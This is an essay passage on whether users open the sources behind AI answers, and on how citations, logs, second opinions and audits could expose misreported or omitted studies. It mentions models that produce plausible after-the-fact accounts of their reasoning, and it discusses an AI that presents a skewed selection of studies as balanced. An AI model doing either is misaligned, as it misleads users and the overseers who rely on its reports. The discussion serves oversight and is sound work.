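The check treats all documents as equally reliable, which can lead a model to a wrong answer. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, but not chewing it. It then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages described chewing as illegal too. An AI using the same check on the school week could find that the studies disagree, but would still have to work out which ones deserve more weight.

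## Whether users check AI sources, and what checking can reveal

The best reply to the objection from curation is probably that users can check citations, whereas a bare verdict gives them nothing to check. But this is a better argument for citations than for balanced answers, because an AI can cite the same studies in support of a verdict. Citations also protect users only if they open the studies, and only against mistakes that the studies would reveal.

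### How often people open the sources

In March 2025, 900 American adults let the Pew Research Center record their web browsing. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. According to Pew's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, they clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1% of visits to pages with a summary, although 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources.

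Many of the searches were probably for simple facts that few people would bother to check, so we can't infer from the figure how often a worried parent would open a study. Pew also counted clicks on only the first three links in each summary. In the browsing data, people clicked ordinary search results on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% without one. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that this difference remained after they accounted for the wording of the search and differences between people, but we can't prove from browsing records that the summaries caused it.

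In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) hid Google's AI summaries from a random group of American users for two weeks in early 2026. On searches that would normally produce a summary, these users averaged 0.61 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.38 for users who saw the summaries. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the summaries accounted for about 8% of all clicks. If that share applies to searches with a summary, people opened a cited source about three times in every 100 such searches (0.08 × 0.38 ≈ 0.03).

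In a British survey described in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), 34% of people said they would click at least one media link in a Google search with an AI summary, and 26% said they would do so in a ChatGPT answer. About a third of people saw no need to click if they completely trusted the source, so a link to a respected journal may reassure a reader who never opens it.

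There is less evidence about chatbots. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students used ChatGPT's references most, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. The sample is too small to show how the public behaves, but these students rarely checked references even though they had an explicit reason to, which most users don't.

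Users can also check an answer by questioning the AI, though this means relying on the same system that made the claim. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 exchanges from real conversations. When an AI's answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation, users questioned or disputed it in 28.7% of their replies. The AI appealed to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of these answers but gave a web address in only 1.33%, although the saved records may have lost some links. The records don't show whether users clicked links, and the conversations came from people who had agreed to share them.

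### Who checks, and when

A citation can increase trust even if nobody checks it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in each answer. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, and some participants saw random links taken from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, though relevant links increased trust further. Five citations did not increase trust more than one did.

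Participants checked the citations on 9.8% of the answers that had any, and gave those answers lower ratings. They chose which answers to check and may have picked ones they already doubted, so the lower ratings don't show that checking reduced their trust. Checking also meant only hovering over a citation to see its web address. The experiment therefore doesn't show what people would think after reading the source, but it suggests that six citations could make a parent more confident in a display of studies even if the parent opens none of them.

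People also check selectively. Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Search Engines in an AI Era*, watched 21 people with research or technical expertise use Google and three AI search tools. Participants clicked nearly four sources per question on Google but about one with the AI tools. The AI average was 1.72 sources when a question went against their view and 0.48 when it agreed with it. A parent who dislikes the four-day week might therefore examine the three studies that found little effect and accept the other three unchecked. The parent would then find mistakes on only one side, and could end up with a less accurate belief than if they had checked nothing.

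People also don't reliably check the answers that most need checking. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on the properties of the answer.

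Better design could make checking easier. Some participants in the research for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) said that clicking through to a source felt like too much effort, and interviewees suggested showing the relevant passage beside the claim. If software copies the passage directly from the study, the AI can't misquote it. But the AI still chooses the passage, and could show a sentence about falling scores while leaving out the next paragraph, which explains them away.

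### What opening a study can reveal

Suppose an AI cites ten studies to a parent and misreports two of them. If the parent opens three at random, the chance that the AI reported all three accurately is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 = 0.467, so the parent has a 53% chance of opening at least one misreported study. Opening only the cited studies gives the parent no chance of opening an eleventh study that the AI left out.

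| Cited studies the parent opens | Chance of opening a misreported study | Chance of opening the omitted study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 53% | 0% |
| 5 | 78% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

The parent also has to notice the mistake. If the parent opens three studies, there is a 46.7% chance that exactly one is misreported and a 6.7% chance that two are. If the parent recognises each mistake half the time, the chance of catching at least one is 0.467 × 0.5 + 0.067 × 0.75, or about 28%. If only one parent in ten opens three studies, fewer than 3% of parents who receive such an answer will discover a mistake in it.

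Comparing summaries with papers can't reveal an omission or show that the ten studies favor a different conclusion from the rest of the literature. The three-and-three display would pass this test. Citations therefore help users check whether the summaries are accurate much more than whether the selection is complete or representative.

The one exception is that a cited paper may mention the missing study when it discusses earlier research, which is why professional reviewers follow references. But the parent would have to read the paper with that in mind, and a paper can't cite later work.

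Users can sometimes check a bare verdict too. If a good systematic review of four-day weeks exists, the parent can compare its conclusion with the AI's. That comparison might even reveal that the verdict rests on an incomplete search, which opening the AI's citations would not.

### Whether a few checkers can protect everyone

Most readers of an encyclopedia never look up its references, but they benefit from the few who do. AI users might benefit in the same way.

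Suppose 1,000 people read a published article that cites ten studies and misreports two, and ten of the readers each open three studies at random. If each of the ten has a 28% chance of catching a mistake, the chance that at least one of them will is 96% (1 − 0.717¹⁰). That reader can report the mistake to the publisher, and a correction helps everyone who reads the article afterwards.

Now suppose an AI writes a separate answer for each of the 1,000 people and misreports different studies each time. The same ten people check, and on average about three find a mistake in their own answer. The other 997 learn nothing from this, because their answers contain different mistakes. The Cochrane test showed that chatbots do cite partly different studies when someone repeats a question.

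The difference matters even more for omissions. One of a published article's 1,000 readers may be a researcher who knows the study on teaching hours and can point out that it is missing. That researcher never sees the AI's private answer to a parent. A published article also attracts readers who disagree with it, and they seem to check most keenly, whereas an AI's answer may have only one reader, who may already agree with it.

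Even a few users who check sources can help correct mistakes that an AI makes repeatedly. If its index contains no reports from school districts, one persistent user could discover and publicise the gap, and the company could fix it for everyone. But someone has to recognise the pattern from individual answers, and a user who sees only one answer has little reason to suspect it.

### How systematic reviews let outsiders check a selection

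Systematic reviewers faced the problem of trusting someone else's selection long before chatbots did. Their solution was to publish how they chose the studies as well as the studies themselves. Many follow PRISMA, a set of guidelines on what a review should report. The review of generative AI by Clark and colleagues shows how this works:

1. They registered a protocol, a plan for the review, in June 2024. Fixing the rules in advance makes it harder for reviewers to choose rules that favour the results they want.
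2. They searched five databases and published the exact search terms, so anyone can repeat the search.
3. They stated which studies qualified. They accepted only peer-reviewed comparisons of generative AI with people, for example, and left out preprints.
4. Two reviewers judged each record independently.
5. They reported how many records remained at each stage and listed the studies they had excluded.

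A reader who knows of a missing study can use this information to work out whether the search failed to find it or the reviewers found it and rejected it. A reader who thinks a review in such a fast-moving field should include preprints can see that they were left out and object.

The published counts contain an error. Clark and colleagues report that they started with 3,071 records, excluded 2,971 based on titles and abstracts, and had 131 left to read in full, but 3,071 − 2,971 is 100. The next step does add up, since excluding 112 of the 131 leaves the 19 studies in the review, so 2,971 may just be a misprint for 2,940. A reader can't be sure which number is wrong, but can see the mismatch and ask about it.

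Reviewers can follow the PRISMA guidelines and still choose poor search terms or misjudge a paper. The reviews that Lau and Golder examined had missed eligible publications that Elicit found. The guidelines make such failures easier for outsiders to find.

Organisations that set standards for reviews have begun to apply the same principle to AI. In a 2025 joint position statement, Cochrane and three similar organisations allowed reviewers to use AI as long as they remain responsible for the review, can show that using AI doesn't make it less rigorous, and report any use in which the AI makes or suggests judgements. Clark and colleagues concluded that generative AI still needed human oversight when used for reviews. A parent's chatbot usually has no reviewer overseeing its answer, so the parent needs a record more than the reader of a systematic review does.

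### What an AI would have to disclose

An AI could match most of these practices without much extra work, because software can save each search as it happens.

| What reviewers publish | What an AI system could save | What an outsider could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Its rules for choosing studies, fixed before the search | Whether the rules changed after the results came in |
| Search terms | Its queries, the databases, the date and the model version | Whether it ever looked for district reports |
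| Criteria | Which places, outcomes and study designs qualified | Whether the criteria shut out good studies |
| Counts | How many studies it found, opened, accepted and showed | That the six on display come from twenty |
| Exclusions | Each rejected study, with a reason | Whether it found the study on teaching hours, and why it dropped it |

A systematic review normally lists every study it includes, but the AI accepted twenty studies and showed the parent six. To give a balanced answer, it would also have to explain how it chose the six and report what the other fourteen found. It could do this briefly: "I found 64 papers and opened 31. Twenty met the criteria, of which sixteen found little effect and four found a loss. I chose three from each group." The parent would then know that the even split was the AI's choice and that most of the studies found little effect.

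The citations in an ordinary answer don't provide such a record. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating them as a complete list of what an AI search tool retrieved, citing research that distinguishes the pages a system visited from those it cited. Marchal and colleagues propose an audit trail, which they compare to the methods section of a scientific paper. On request, the AI would explain which tools it used, how it vetted sources and how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence. They also want it to state what would invalidate its conclusion.

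Marchal and colleagues note that current models can produce a plausible account of their reasoning for an answer they had already chosen. This is a good reason for software to record searches and page visits automatically instead of asking the model to describe them afterwards. Reasons for rejecting a study are harder to record automatically because they have to come from the model.

Even with a complete log, the parent would have to trust the AI in some respects. The AI might have wrongly classed a study as finding little effect, and no log can list a study that was missing from every database. Most parents wouldn't read the log, but a researcher could use it to check the selection without starting from scratch. A company could make such checks more useful by saving one public list of studies for each common question and drawing its answers from that list. A few people checking the list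 on school weeks could then protect everyone who asked about them, as a few checkers do for readers of a published article.

### Other ways to test the selection

Without such a record, the parent could ask a second AI the same question. If the two searches are independent, the parent can estimate how many studies both missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the first AI lists ten studies and the second lists eight, with four on both lists. The second AI found four of the first one's ten, or 40%, so its eight studies are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 20. The two lists contain 14 different studies, so about six are still missing.

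The estimate depends on the searches being independent. If both AIs favour large and famous studies, their lists might share seven studies instead of four. The same calculation would then give a total of about 11, the number of different studies on the two lists, and the parent would wrongly conclude that nothing is missing. Marchal and colleagues warn that systems trained on overlapping data for similar purposes may converge in this way. However, *From Prompt to Recommendation* cites research that found little overlap between the sources used by Google Search, its AI summaries and Gemini, so a second system may well find something new.

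In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web did not. This result probably overstates the value of second opinions, because the researchers had planted the chatbot's wrong answers and there was no particular reason for another AI to repeat them. A second AI mainly reduces the parent's reliance on one company's index and one model's tendencies.

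Asking the same AI again reduces the effect of luck. If each search has a 40% chance of finding a study, three independent searches will all miss it about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and ten will all miss it less than 1% of the time. But repeated searches can't find a study that isn't in the index.

The parent could also ask, "What is the strongest study you left out?" If the AI names the study on teaching hours, the parent can open it. If the AI answers that it left out nothing important, that is weaker evidence. Suppose the AI would name an important omitted study 60% of the time if there was one, and would wrongly name something 5% of the time if there wasn't. An answer of "nothing important" would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42, and would lower the parent's estimate of the chance of an important omission from 50% to only about 30%.

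These figures are invented, and the real ones would depend on whether the AI searched again or only reconsidered what it had already found. A new search seems much more useful, since an AI can't reconsider a study it has never seen. The request therefore works best against display errors, where the AI found a study but didn't show it. The parent still has to trust the AI's judgment about which study is strongest.

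Outside audits can detect problems that no single answer reveals. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined all 2,848 answers that four AI search tools gave to 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The citations were concentrated on certain websites, with a Gini index of 0.68, where 0 means that every site gets an equal share and values near 1 mean that a few sites get almost everything. Concentration isn't necessarily a fault, because some sites deserve more citations than others. To find out whether the selections are fair, auditors would have to compare them with a good independent list of studies, as researchers did with the Cochrane reviews.

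An audit like that could replace a company's assurances with a measured error rate. If auditors found that an AI's displays matched the overall direction of the literature on 95 of 100 social policy questions, the parent would have a reason to rely on the next display. The parent would still have to trust the auditors and hope that the company hadn't changed the model since the audit. The audit also wouldn't show whether the answer about school weeks matched the literature.
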